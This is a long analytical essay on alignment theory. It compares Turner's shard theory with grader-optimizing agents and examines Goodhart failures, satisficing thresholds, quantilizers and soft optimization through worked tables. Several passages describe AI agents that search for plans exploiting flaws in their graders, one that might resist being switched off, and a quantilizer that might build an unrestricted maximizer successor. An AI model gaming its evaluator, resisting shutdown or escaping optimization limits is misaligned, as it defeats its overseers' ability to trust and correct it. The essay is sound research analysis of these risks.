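Turner's supporters sometimes went further and claimed that grader-optimization defeats itself, so that even an agent with bad goals would abandon it on reflection. Shah's counterexample was AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. The reward comes from outside the agent, so Shah counts AIXI as a grader-optimizer. He sees no sense in which AIXI would serve its own interests better if it stopped pursuing reward. An agent can judge its grader mistaken only if another part of the agent applies a different standard, and AIXI has no such part.

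A commenter defending Turner's position, apparently Foster again, conceded that he had claimed too much. He had been picturing a grader that predicts a plan's consequences and then scores them, so that the agent could recognize a wrong prediction as a mistake. He agreed that "mistaken" might have no meaning in other designs. He kept the narrower claim that people who build and run a grader-optimizer that works as intended should expect one part of their program to search for weaknesses in another.

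Shah accepts that people and a grader-optimizer can have conflicting goals, but he thinks the same is true of people and an agent with slightly wrong values. One of Turner's own examples shows why the agent needn't be in conflict with itself. A man called Bill wants only to believe that he has acquired real diamonds, and he studies neuroscience to delude himself better. Bill is useless to anyone who wants diamonds, but Shah finds his goal perfectly coherent. Bill might even check that putting electrodes in his brain wouldn't turn him into somebody else before he could enjoy the belief.

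Foster's remaining argument was that grader-optimization gives developers two ways to fail. They have to find a grader that the proposer can't exploit and make the proposer aim at that grader. With an agent like value-child, they only have to make the agent care about diamonds. Shah doesn't accept this kind of counting, because two small errors can do less damage than one big one. Foster is right that the grader adds a requirement, but to show that the whole design is worse, he would also need to show that making an agent care about diamonds isn't much harder than making it care about a grade.

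### Is this just adversarial Goodhart?

David Manheim suggested that Turner look at how his argument relates to the types of Goodhart failure. In the scheme Manheim had published with Garrabrant, a failure is adversarial when another agent exploits the proxy, and he thought grader-optimization was clearly of this type. He mentioned in particular Campbell's law, the observation from social science that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

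In his second essay, Turner allows that "Goodhart" may be an accurate description, but he thinks the label obscures what is happening. Suppose one person is fanatical about pink diamonds and another about white ones. Turner expects a superintelligent version of either to make diamonds, but he doesn't expect this of a superintelligent AI system that cares about evaluations of diamonds. He says we have to ask, step by step, what each agent would do, rather than just note that pink diamonds are a closer proxy for white ones than evaluations are. In his example, only the AI system would have a reason to try to influence the evaluator.

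Removing the adversary from inside the agent deals with only one of the four types of Goodhart failure in Manheim's classification. Regressional error still affects value-child whenever he compares plans using imperfect predictions. Extremal failure can still affect him if he becomes powerful enough to reach situations very different from the ones in which he learned what hard work was.

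## How would an agent with learned values choose without maximizing a score?

Turner argues that such an agent has no overall score to maximize. It has many learned habits, which he calls values or value shards, and each affects its decisions only in some situations. In a third essay from 2022, he claims that imperfect values can be good enough. He also claims that values guide an agent's search for plans, and that the agent isn't searching for whatever would activate those values most strongly. Finally, he claims that an agent able to predict the results of its own thinking will avoid ideas that would exploit flaws in its values.

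### What is a value shard?

Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory to explain how people come to have values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, so the person's brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. Similar situations are then more likely to prompt similar thoughts.

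Turner writes the agent's whole way of deciding as a function, π: C → A. Here C is the set of mental contexts the agent can be in, and A is the set of actions open to it. Researchers call π the agent's policy. A shard is one part of the brain or neural network that computes π. (Turner admits that a fixed set of actions is an oversimplification, because a person also chooses what to think about next.)

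His main example is a person who values candy. The candy shard consists of a few thousand smaller rules, which tens of thousands of experiences have put in place over a lifetime. He spells out three of them:

- If candy is in the centre of the person's view, grab it.
- If the person is hungry and low on sugar, and the current plan could lead to candy, make getting candy a subgoal.
- If the person hears the word "candy" while hungry, salivate.

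These rules only make certain next steps more likely, and none of them rates a possible world by how much candy it contains. As an invented example, suppose a hungry person is passing a sweet shop. Three candy rules add 1, 0.6 and 0.4 points to going in, and a thrift shard adds 1 point to walking on. If the chance of each step is proportional to e raised to the power of its points, the person goes in 73% of the time. That falls to 65% without the weakest candy rule, and to 27% without any of the three.

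### How much can a value lose?

Turner says the person would probably still value candy if they lost many rules, or if some rules became weaker or responded to slightly different cues, such as the word "sweets" instead of "candy". He makes a similar point about two students who care about school. One is slightly keener on grades and practises test-taking tricks, while the other is keener on learning and forgets a few quizzes because they read too much physics. Both will probably learn a lot and get good grades.

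Other changes would matter more. If flowers replaced candy throughout the rules, the person would eat flowers when hungry, and if the candy shard hardly ever became active, it would have little effect on their life. But Turner doesn't think a value has to work well in every context, because an agent can avoid the bad ones. He describes a man who is kind except at one particular holiday home, where he becomes angry and abusive towards his wife. If the man knows this about himself and isn't already there, he will keep away from the house and try to get rid of the impulse.

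This dependence on context can also cause trouble for developers because, as Charles Foster points out, an influence an AI system learns in one context may not be active in another where they want it. Another reader worried that making the candy shard a little stronger might suddenly make "kill all humans, take their candy" an attractive plan. Turner agreed that such sudden changes would happen and called them a key source of danger. He thinks many other changes would be harmless, and he wants to understand which are which. The candy example makes it plausible that values can survive some damage, but it doesn't show how much damage a powerful AI system's values could survive.

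Steven Byrnes objected that this tolerance is unrelated to the absence of a grader. For example, a grader could compare each plan with a billion stored patterns, each with its own grade, and return a weighted average. Developers could probably delete a few patterns and it would work as before.

Byrnes is right, and his example shows why tolerance for missing parts isn't enough. Deleting patterns at random is a mild test, and a grader that passes it could still give an absurdly high grade to a plan designed to match thousands of patterns for the wrong reasons. Turner therefore needs his second claim, that no part of the agent searches for such plans.

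Byrnes also suspected that Turner was really criticizing a simple kind of grader, one that nobody updates, that can't mark a plan down for seeming sketchy, and that has to handle an enormous range of plans. Turner later attributed much of their apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing.

### Is "maximize my candy-value" a type error?

Turner thinks that talking about maximizing a value is like making a type error in programming, which applies an operation to the wrong kind of object, such as taking the square root of a word. A learned value, or shard, takes in a context and influences the next decision. It need not rank outcomes, let alone give them numbers, so there may be no quantity to maximize.

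Someone could still try to maximize a physical feature of the shard, such as how fast its output neurons fire. As in the earlier diamond example, Turner expects such a search to find a way to overstimulate the shard, even in a person who cares about candy in the normal way. He is therefore confident that his brain contains no formula that scientists could extract and safely optimize as hard as they like.

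He concedes that the complaint is partly pedantic, because people who talk about maximizing their values often just mean doing as well as possible by the things they care about.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) proposes a theory of human decision-making with no numerical rewards or utilities. In this theory, people act by pattern completion. A neural network predicts what comes next from the contents of working memory, much as a language model predicts the next word, and a goal affects behaviour by influencing those predictions. The paper argues that pattern completion explains at least as much as reward-based theories and is simpler, but it doesn't claim to show that those theories fit the data less well.

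If that is right, an agent can make intelligent choices without storing a score. But the paper also describes how pattern completion can simulate something fundamental to reward-based theories, so a system with no stored score might still behave as if it had one. The type-error claim gives developers a reason not to expect a ready-made score inside an agent, but it is much less useful for predicting which plans the agent will choose.

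### The planning program

At the end of the essay, Turner sketches a program for an agent that values diamonds. He calls it preliminary and says it leaves a lot out. It is meant to work like this:

1. Start with the plan of doing nothing.
2. Use the world model, the part of the agent that makes predictions, to predict what this plan would lead to.
3. Use the diamond shard to turn the predicted consequences into a number, and store that number as the score to beat.
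4. Get five possible changes to the plan from the world model.
5. Apply one of the changes to make a new plan, and predict its consequences.
6. If the diamond shard rates these consequences above the stored score, adopt the new plan, store its score and return to step 4. Otherwise try the next change.
7. If none of the five changes helps, carry out the plan. This may involve another search that uses a different method and starts from a different plan. If the agent still isn't finished, return to step 4.

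The printed code has two mistakes. In step 5, it predicts the consequences of the old plan instead of the new one, so the score never rises and the agent does nothing. In step 6, after adopting a change, it continues through the same five suggestions instead of getting new ones, so the agent may carry out a plan it could easily have improved. Turner's comments in the code make his intention clear, and neither mistake affects his argument.

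The intended program is a form of hill-climbing, because it keeps moving to a nearby plan that a learned evaluation scores higher. This fits awkwardly with the type-error claim, since the program's diamond shard takes in consequences and returns a number, and someone could run argmax on that number. Turner says a real shard agent would be less orderly, reasoning and updating at the same time. If so, the program doesn't show how a real shard agent would plan.

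Rohin Shah thought the program looked like an ordinary planner that picks plans for their predicted results. Its five suggestions seemed to serve only to find high-scoring plans, so he asked why it wasn't a grader-optimizer. Turner compared it to gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. Each small change in training is meant to reduce a measure of error called the loss, but training doesn't reliably reach the lowest possible loss. He cited evidence from Pope that a small language model can reach a lower loss by learning from a larger model than by ordinary training. Shah accepted most of the details but didn't see how they changed the conclusion.

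### What keeps the errors small?

How much the program overrates its plans depends on the suggestions. Suppose each suggestion is an unrelated plan with a random score, and doing nothing scores below all of them. On average, the program then stops at a plan that scores about as high as the best of nine random plans. In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, where all the options are equally good, the program would overestimate that plan by about 1.5 standard deviations.

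Now suppose each suggestion is a small addition to the current plan and is equally likely to raise or lower the plan's score. All five suggestions fail only one time in 32, so the agent makes 31 improvements on average before it stops. If the real effects and the errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large, half of the total gain in score is real and half is error, so the agent still benefits from searching. The program becomes dangerous when the suggestions include bad plans with very large upward errors.

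Turner expects such suggestions to be rare because training also shapes which plans the agent thinks of. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman think of different plans, as well as rating plans differently. If training has rewarded an agent for getting diamonds, its world model will mostly generate plans for getting diamonds. If training has rewarded it for high outputs from a diamond grader, it will have learned tricks for dealing with the grader, and it might well think of studying the grader's code. Turner therefore objects to treating the generation and rating of plans as separate parts that developers could swap at will.

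Shah replied that both agents choose plans by the output of a predictive model, which predicts the number of diamonds for one agent and the grader's verdict for the other. If the grader gave low marks to plans that would lead to someone tricking it, the second agent might produce diamonds too. He also pointed out that if the difference comes from what training rewarded, Turner has to compare the two kinds of training, but his essays had mostly compared the finished agents.

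Shah's criticism seems fair, because nothing in the program rejects an overrated plan once the world model has suggested it. A plan with an absurdly high score will pass step 6 even when the current plan is so good that ordinary improvements are hard to find. Turner accepts that the diamond shard could overrate a plan suggested by accident, and he relies on the agent not looking for such plans.

Another commenter thought that dividing agents into two kinds made it harder to see what kept them safe. The commenter listed features that developers could combine to different degrees, such as searching only near a starting plan, using suggestions that do not account for certain tricks, and having a world model that predicts the agent's own behaviour well. Turner partly agreed but still sees a natural division between agents that plan in order to get high ratings and agents whose plans get high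 ratings as a side effect.

### Thinking about what to think about

Turner's third claim is about reflective agents, which can predict the results of their own thinking. Suppose an agent that wants diamonds can spend its time either on plans that involve simulating hostile superintelligences or on better ways to make diamonds. A simulated superintelligence might trick the agent into believing that the simulation itself would produce endless diamonds. The agent predicts that thinking about such plans would lead to few real diamonds, so it works on better ways to make them.

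Turner describes this as two separate evaluations. If the agent considered the hostile plan in detail, it would give the plan the largest number it could store. But it gives the act of considering the plan a score of −1, so it never does. The program has no separate step for scoring whether to consider a plan, but it could still do this if a plan can be "search among these ideas next", because the diamond shard would then rate the predicted results of the search.

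This protection depends on how well the agent can predict its own mistakes. Suppose one plan in a million is a trap, and the agent recognizes 99% of traps before considering them. If it searches a million plans, this foresight reduces its chance of considering at least one trap from 63% to 1%. If it searches 100 million plans, the chance is back to 63%. The agent can therefore search 100 times as many plans as it could without foresight at the same risk, but it needs better foresight to search more widely than that without increasing the risk.

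Wei Dai described a similar trade-off in his own thinking. Considering more plans makes him more likely to find an unusually good one, but also more likely to do something really bad. He can direct his search more carefully, or improve his judgment so that he can search more widely without as much risk. He asked whether someone who did both, and ended up considering very many plans, would at some point become a grader-optimizer. Turner said no, because that person wouldn't particularly want to be handed the plan they would rate highest. They might be curious about it, but they wouldn't want it in order to carry it out.

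Turner also imagines Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, objecting that an agent that keeps getting smarter in effect considers more and more options, so the curse should come back. Turner answers that an agent that cares about diamonds wouldn't want to become "smart" in a way that made it delude itself. The imagined Soares replies that the AI system then has its own alignment problem to solve. Turner agrees, but he thinks the system would have advantages that people lack and expects it to succeed.

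### An evaluator that knows it is imperfect

Vivek Hebbar suggested another way to understand an agent that distrusts its own ratings. In his framework, the agent is loyal to an ideal utility function, U_ideal, which it can't compute directly, so it uses an evaluator, Eval, to approximate it. Suppose the agent uses Eval to judge the plan "search widely and do whatever Eval rates highest". Eval accounts for its own flaws and predicts that such a search would find something that scores very well by Eval and badly by U_ideal. Eval therefore gives the plan a low rating, and the agent doesn't carry it out. The agent would also willingly replace Eval with a better approximation.

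Hebbar's framework makes clear what it means for an agent's own evaluation to be mistaken, because the agent has a second standard, U_ideal, by which that evaluation can be wrong. AIXI had no such standard for its reward.

Dai found the idea tempting, but he didn't know what his own ideal utility function was. One candidate is coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. But Dai had only learned of it from a blog post, and he wondered what he could have been approximating before then. He knew his judgment was fallible because he had done things he later regretted. Another commenter proposed comparing foresight with hindsight, which lets people recognize mistakes without an ideal utility function. For example, an investor may discover that a strategy was riskier than it looked, and someone persuaded to try coffee may find it disgusting.

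Turner thinks shards account for all of a person's decision-making, including noticing bad judgment and improving it. He doesn't think people also have a sophisticated utility function to which they are really loyal. His picture of the mind is simpler, and it can explain how an agent corrects its predictions. If a plan produces fewer diamonds than the agent expected, the agent can learn from that.

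It is less clear how the agent would correct its idea of what a diamond is. Commenters on one of the essays discussed a value function that rates "liemonds" as highly as diamonds. One argued that other parts of the agent might tell the two apart and reject a plan to make liemonds, but conceded that this protection disappears if no part of the agent can tell them apart.

### How values can still be fooled

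Turner doesn't claim that learned values are safe from deception. The planning program relies on the world model's predictions, so it could make the same mistake value-child makes when he asks a friend to operate on his brain. Turner also expects value-child to encounter adversarial inputs if someone who wants him to stop working controls what he sees.

Another failure comes from inside the agent. Suppose a shard that favours luxury goods prompts a plan to buy a golden laptop. The plan includes the thought that the purchase will stimulate the economy and so help people. That thought activates the agent's altruism shard, which makes the purchase more likely. Turner says that in people this is usually called motivated reasoning.

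The laptop case is a problem for the claim that agents don't optimize against their own values, because another part of the agent is selecting plans partly for their effect on the altruism shard, even though that shard isn't searching for ways to fool itself. Turner expects this kind of deception to end once an agent is smart enough for its shards to reach some kind of agreement. That may happen, but greater intelligence could also make the deceptive plans more persuasive, and he doesn't explain why the agreement would come first.

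### Would a reflective agent keep its shards?

Turner expects reflection to protect an agent's values, but some critics expect it to replace them with something easier to maximize. One commenter imagined that value-child's school closes in a pandemic and he moves to a tropical island, where his grandmother spoils him. Most of the situations that used to prompt him to work hard are gone. But he can notice that his old habits made him work hard, adopt hard work as an explicit goal, and plan for it anywhere, without waiting for new habits to form.

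This commenter agreed that an agent can't maximize shards, but argued that it can maximize a goal inferred from them. Goodhart's curse could then apply, because the inferred goal may lead to very different behaviour than the shards would.

Another commenter doubted that the explicit goal could work without the shard. The two discussed a person who dislikes spiders and considers sleeping in a haunted house to win a bet. The first commenter said that the person's no-spiders shard might have no effect, because the person never pictures a spider while planning, whereas someone with an explicit rule against spiders would check for them. The second replied that checking achieves nothing unless the thought of spiders puts the person off, and that the shard makes the thought unpleasant.

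They also disagreed about planning. The second commenter thought that an agent plans by running its shards repeatedly on their own outputs, much as a language model writes a paragraph by predicting one word after another. In this view, the agent has no separate planner that could take over from the shards. The first commenter thought the planner was separate, but admitted being unsure how an agent would come to maximize the goals it had inferred.

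A later online discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, revisits the theory now that AI systems write out some of their reasoning. One participant thinks shard theory describes fairly well how current language models make decisions, and agrees that these models neither maximize anything nor aim at reward. But the participant expects both to change as systems become more intelligent and reflective, and calls the theory "dangerously incomplete" as a model of people and of future AI systems. The discussion offers no experiment to support this prediction.

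The person who started the discussion had also expected a more goal-directed shard to take control eventually. LawrenceC's list of the theory's main theses already includes the prediction that "agentic shards will seize power", so the person was unsure whether the theory is supposed to hold after that happens. If one shard did take control, the agent might have something close to a single standard for judging plans, and the type-error claim would offer little protection. The agent could still want diamonds rather than high ratings for its diamond plans, but its safety would depend much more on whether that shard represented diamonds correctly.

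## How strong must selection be for the effect to appear?

Quite weak selection can produce the effect if many of the available options are bad and their ratings are noisy. Rohin Shah argues that avoiding argmax gives little protection, because a useful AI system has to act on plans that something has selected very strongly.

### Taking the first option that looks good enough

Changing how the agent chooses in the ten-option example can test this. Good options are still worth $10 and have precise estimates, and bad ones are still worth −$20 and have very noisy estimates. But instead of comparing options, the agent draws them one at a time from a large pool and takes the first one with an estimate above a fixed threshold, a rule known as satisficing.

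Suppose half the pool is bad and the threshold is $6. A good option passes about 98% of the time and a bad one about 40% of the time, so 71% of the accepted options are good. Their average true value is about $1.30. The same calculation gives the other figures:

| Threshold | Half bad: average number drawn | Half bad: average true value | 1% bad: average number drawn | 1% bad: average true value |
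|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random pick) | 1 | −$5.0 | 1 | $9.7 |
| $6 | 1.5 | $1.3 | 1.0 | $9.9 |
| $9 | 1.9 | −$0.7 | 1.5 | $9.8 |
| $12 | 3.8 | −$11.1 | 6.2 | $9.3 |
| $15 | 5.4 | −$19.5 | 102 | −$1.1 |
| $20 | 5.8 | −$20.0 | 290 | −$20.0 |

Shah is right that the effect doesn't need argmax. With a threshold of $15 and a pool that is half bad, the agent looks at five or six options on average and ends up with a bad one 98% of the time. The threshold is higher than the value of any good option, so most of the options that pass do so because of large errors in their estimates, even though the agent isn't trying to exploit those errors.

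The table also shows that the effect depends on the proposer. The average true value falls below zero at a threshold of about $8.50 when half of the proposed options are bad, and at about $14.90 when only 1% are. A careful proposer therefore raises the threshold at which the harm appears, but doesn't remove the harm. Even if only one option in a million is bad, a threshold of $20 brings the average down to about −$6, although the agent has to look at about 1.6 million options first.

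At a threshold of about $10.60, good and bad options are equally likely to pass, so the agent does exactly as well as a random pick. This threshold is the same whatever the proposer does. Selection helps below it and hurts above it.

The chance of accepting a bad option is at most the share of bad options in the pool multiplied by the average number of options drawn, because the agent can only accept a bad option if it has drawn one. With 1% bad options and a threshold of $12, this limit is 6.2% and the actual chance is 2.3%. The limit also applies to an agent that draws a fixed number of options and takes the highest-rated one.

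### Discounting noisy estimates

The agent could protect itself with Smith and Winkler's correction. If half the pool is bad and the agent uses the same prior as in the ten-option example, a bad option needs an original estimate of about $900 to pass a threshold of $15 after correction. That estimate is more than nine standard deviations above the option's true value, so the agent will almost never see one that high.

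It therefore gets a good option nearly every time, even at the threshold that was disastrous before. But it wastes effort, because it looks at about 540 options on average before it finds a good one with a lucky estimate.

This only works if the agent knows which estimates are noisy. If it thinks they are all as precise as the good ones, the average true value at $15 is about −$19.70.

A partial mistake can also lead to losses. Suppose the agent recognizes the noise in 99% of the bad options but treats the remaining 1% as precise. At a threshold of $6, this hardly matters, and the options it accepts are worth about $9.90 on average. At $15, the average falls to −$4.80, about the same as a random pick, because good options pass so rarely that the few misjudged bad options make up half of what the agent accepts. Yudkowsky predicted that a wide enough search would find the flaws in any such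 correction, and here a high threshold has the same effect.

Pessimism, a related approach, penalizes options with uncertain ratings. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies it for best-of-N sampling, in which an AI system generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. Pessimism also needs a reliable measure of uncertainty.

A result in the paper bounds how much an agent gives up by searching less. If the true quality of the answers is normally distributed, the best of N answers is on average at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations better than a typical one, even with a perfect judge. That limit is 3.7 for a thousand answers and 5.3 for a million, so in this case searching a thousand times as widely brings only a modest gain.

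### Light and heavy tails

So far, the bad options have had the largest errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) instead study errors independent of V, and consider the average V of all options with U above some threshold. They note that this could describe a satisficing agent that, like the one above, picks an acceptable action at random.

Their proofs show the same pattern as the earlier essay on heavy tails. Raising the threshold keeps increasing the average V when the error's tail is light enough, but eventually yields no gain when that tail is sufficiently heavier than V's.

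For example, let V be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table compares two kinds of error. One has the same distribution as V, and the other is heavy-tailed, exceeding any x ≥ 1 with probability 1/x³.

| Threshold for U | Average V, normal error | Average V, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

Moderate selection helps in both cases. With the heavy-tailed error, stronger selection then loses nearly all the gain, because a score of 100 almost always comes from one enormous error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) separately proves that the law depends critically on the tail of the gap between goal and measure.

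Light tails in the error are not enough to prevent the effect if the error depends on V, and Kwa and colleagues think it probably does in practice. In their counterexample, V again has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Options with V between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a variance of 4, and the rest have no error. As the threshold rises, nearly all the options that pass have V between −1 and 1.

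The paper gives the limit of the average V as 0, but it should be 1, because the noisy options with the highest V need the smallest error to pass. The paper's point still holds, since the average V still stops rising. If the noisy group instead had V between −3 and −2, the limit would be −2, which is much worse than a random pick. Which options have the large errors can therefore matter as much as the shape of the error distribution.

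Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are trained to predict how people would rate a language model's answers. The larger reward model's scores on 16,000 short texts written by a language model were roughly normally distributed. This suggests light-tailed errors, although the researchers couldn't search every possible text. Even so, other researchers have measured overoptimization in reward models, where more selection eventually lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on V.

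*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, suggests that as optimization gets stronger, the four types of Goodhart failure tend to appear in roughly this order: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. If that is right, good results under weak selection are poor evidence of what will happen under stronger selection. This is especially true for adversarial failures, which may not appear at all until the optimization is powerful.

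### Quantilizers

If harm grows with the strength of selection, designers could try to limit that strength. Jessica Taylor proposed a way to do this while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of a system that maximizes its winnings on the stock market without caring whether it causes a crash. Her alternative, called a quantilizer, works like this:

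1. Start with a base distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human trader might take.
2. Rank the actions by U.
3. Keep the top fraction q of the distribution, for example the top 10%.
4. Pick one of these actions at random, in proportion to its original probability.

This makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely as before and rules out the others. If p(a) is the original probability of action a and c(a) is its cost, which is never negative, then:

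expected cost = Σ (p(a)/q)·c(a) over the top actions ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a)·c(a) over all actions

A 10% quantilizer therefore causes at most ten times the expected harm of the base distribution, however badly U measures what people want. If a human trader causes a crash once in a million trades, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 100,000.

The agent with a threshold is already a kind of quantilizer, because taking the first option that passes amounts to picking at random from the fraction of the pool that passes. In the pool with 1% bad options, a threshold of $15 selects roughly the top 1%. Taylor's design fixes the fraction instead of the score, so its users know the limit on the harm in advance. In the same pool, a 10% quantilizer gets about $8.90 on average, and the bound guarantees at least $7. But when half the pool is bad, nearly all of the top 10% are bad, and the quantilizer gets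 −$20.

Taylor also proved that if no action may become more than a fixed number of times as likely as it was in the base distribution, a quantilizer gets the highest expected U, as *When to use quantilization* explains. A commenter on *Explained simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, thinks this makes quantilizers suitable when people can easily specify a safe policy but know nothing about the harm other actions would do, except that it is never negative.

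*Another view of quantilizers* connects quantilizers to Goodhart's law. A quantilizer relies on the proxy U being a good guide on average over ordinary actions, and it limits how far its choices depart from those actions.

*Embedded Agency* compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. Someone has to supply a heap that is mostly sound, but nobody has to inspect every apple. The essay raises the question of where such trusted distributions would come from.

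Turner and Baker ask much the same question. They also doubt that any suitable fraction exists if all possible plans are equally likely under the base distribution. They object to satisficing on similar grounds, because a random plan that passes a high threshold for diamonds might still tend to involve building a malign superintelligence.

Repeated choices also weaken a quantilizer's guarantee. If a 10% quantilizer chooses separately on each of five days, a harmful sequence of actions can become 100,000 (10⁵) times as likely as it was under the base distribution. To keep the original guarantee, the system would have to choose the whole five-day plan at once, which is much harder. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

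Developers already use a different limit when they train language models from human feedback: a penalty on the model's KL divergence from its starting point. KL divergence is the average, over the model's new choices, of the logarithm of how much more likely each choice has become. Because it is an average, it can stay small even when a rare action becomes far more likely.

A 10% quantilizer has a KL divergence of about 2.3 and can raise the chance of a one-in-a-billion disaster to at most one in 100 million. A system limited only to the same KL divergence could raise the chance of that disaster to about 13%. Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average reward with a KL divergence close to zero.

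### Soft optimization and stopping early

Taylor's bound doesn't determine how small q should be. Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, suggests basing q on how reliable the system's model of human values is. People measure this reliability by testing how well the system predicts human ratings on examples it hasn't seen. Gillen calls his approach soft optimization, a form of mild optimization. Its base distribution imitates what humans would do.

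The simplest bound follows from Taylor's inequality. If the system's ratings are off by $1 on average over ordinary plans, they are off by at most $10 on average over the plans a 10% quantilizer (q = 10%) would choose. Keeping that bound to $5 requires a q of at least 20%. More accurate ratings allow a smaller q for the same bound.

Gillen's own version chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across every set of values consistent with the measured reliability. That policy is often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also avoids the very highest-rated plans because their ratings are too uncertain.

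This answers Turner and Baker's question about where the base distribution and the threshold come from, at least for tasks that people can demonstrate and judge. A reader pointed out that the method would still slightly favour overrated plans. Gillen agreed, but expects this effect to stay constant as the system improves, because q shrinks only when the ratings improve.

He also admits to some larger gaps. The reliability measure provides little information about situations missing from the test examples, and people would be tempted to bypass the limit on the system's abilities. A quantilizer might also build a successor that is a maximizer. His team at AI Safety Camp, a research program, later studied variations of the quantilizer and described them in *AISC team report*.

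Gillen originally wrote that any useful agent must do something equivalent to optimizing against an internal grader. Turner replied that using a grader doesn't make an agent a grader-optimizer, and Gillen withdrew the remark. Gillen then guessed that grader-optimizers are agents that come close to argmax, while the agents Turner prefers are more like soft optimizers. Turner said that the term refers to the agent's purpose, and that an agent can be very good at achieving its goals without approximating argmax.

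Gillen and Turner describe different causes of the same failure. The agent with the $15 threshold doesn't want high ratings, but it still does terribly, so Gillen has good reason to limit the amount of selection. Turner's distinction matters more for which options enter the pool. An agent that wants high ratings will look for bad options with large errors, so it could turn the pool with 1% bad options into the one where half are bad.

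Neth discusses a remedy he calls chill optimization, which sets no limit in advance. People let a system maximize a proxy until things start to get worse, then stop it and look for a better proxy. They need to know whether true value is rising or falling, but they don't need to measure it exactly. Neth warns that the harm may be delayed or have other causes, and that an AI system might resist being switched off.

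The early signs can be hard to spot. In the table's pool with 1% bad options, raising the threshold from $6 to $9 lowers the average true value by about five cents, which would take many thousands of trials to detect reliably. At a threshold of $15, the loss is more than $10.

### Does it help to compare only three plans?

Turner doubts that real agents select nearly as hard as these examples suggest. He told Wei Dai that he considers three plans at most, and asked how large the risk of meeting an adversarial one is. If his habits of thought produce a disastrous plan one time in a billion, picking the best of three raises the chance to at most three in a billion.

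Taking the highest-rated of the three plans is literally argmax, as Dai suspected. But choosing from only three is very weak selection, which supports Turner's view in this case.

Shah replies that a small search doesn't make an agent safe by itself, because the process that proposed the three plans didn't pick them at random. If an agent has 10²⁰ possible plans, narrowing them down to three takes about 65 bits of selection, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. Choosing one of the three adds only about 1.6 bits. If the agent is competent, the proposal process has already done nearly all the selecting.

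Turner points out that training shapes which plans an agent thinks of, but this is reassuring only if training rewarded the right things. If it rewarded plans for getting high estimates, the agent may learn to propose plans that exploit errors in those estimates.

Small errors can build up in this way even when each search is short. Suppose an agent starts with the pool in which 1% of the options are bad, and uses a threshold of $12. After each round, training makes the proposer suggest good and bad options in the proportions the agent just accepted. The share of bad options rises to 2.3% after one round, 43% after five and 98% after ten. The agent doesn't look at more than about six options on average in any round before choosing.

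With a threshold of $6, the same training makes the proposer safer. Good options pass more often than bad ones, so after five rounds only about one option in 9,000 is bad.

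## Do wrongly learned values bring the same problem back?

Wrongly learned values can lead to the same bad outcomes, though not always in the same way. An agent that never fools itself about diamonds is useful to its makers only if it means the same thing by "diamond" as they do. Rohin Shah thinks the difficulty of ensuring this cancels most of the advantage that Turner claims for learned values. Turner thinks it is a separate and less demanding problem than building a grader that nobody can fool.

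### Shah's argument from selection

Shah's argument doesn't depend on how an AI system thinks:

1. A useful AI system carries out plans that some process has selected very strongly.
2. Its makers want the process to select for good outcomes. In nearly every promising proposal, people provide information about what is good, and this information influences what the process selects for.
3. If this influence goes slightly wrong, the process selects strongly for something slightly different.
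4. Strong selection amplifies the difference. Human value is also fragile, meaning that a small departure from it can lose most of what people care about. The outcome is therefore bad.

The third step means that an agent aiming at a grade may trick the grader, and that an agent with learned values may have learned the wrong ones. Shah objects that Turner's essays discuss tricked graders at length but wrong values only briefly, so they don't compare the two designs fairly.

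He asks why the mother in Turner's parable would get value-child and not "almost-value-child", a boy who values doing challenging things that require hard work. This boy enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. He cares less about his grades than his mother does, and he isn't fooling himself or her.

Turner called this kind of argument vague and said it proved too much. He wanted a step-by-step account of what goes on inside the agent. Shah asked him to name a false conclusion that the argument would support.

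Turner also replied that values don't have to be perfect. He imagines having a shard that controls all his decisions, but only when someone shows him a certain QR code, and says his life would probably turn out much the same. Shah agrees that some imperfections are harmless and says he never claimed otherwise. He is less worried about a value that is missing a few rules than about one that favours the wrong thing.

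Suppose an agent in training tries a plan that produces pictures of diamonds. The developers mistake the pictures for real diamonds and reward the agent. The agent then acquires a shard that favours plans for making pictures of diamonds.

In another of Shah's cases, the developers reward the agent for thinking "this will make pretty, transparent rocks". They judge the result correctly, since the thought does lead to diamonds. But the agent learns to favour pretty, transparent rocks, and later fills the universe with clear quartz.

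Turner says that values do the optimizing and that nothing in the agent optimizes against them. Shah replies that this is why wrong values are dangerous. A shard that favours quartz can use all of the agent's knowledge and planning ability to get quartz.

### How many judgments must the developers get right?

Turner's answer depends partly on how much the developers have to judge. A grader has to be robust to every plan that a proposer might find, whereas developers who teach an agent to value diamonds only have to give suitable rewards in situations that actually occur. In the training Turner imagines, they check whether the agent approaches a diamond, perhaps 50 to 1,000 times. A mistaken reward slightly strengthens some irrelevant habit, such as turning around near a wall. Turner can accept such mistakes as long as the agent ends up with a powerful diamond shard.

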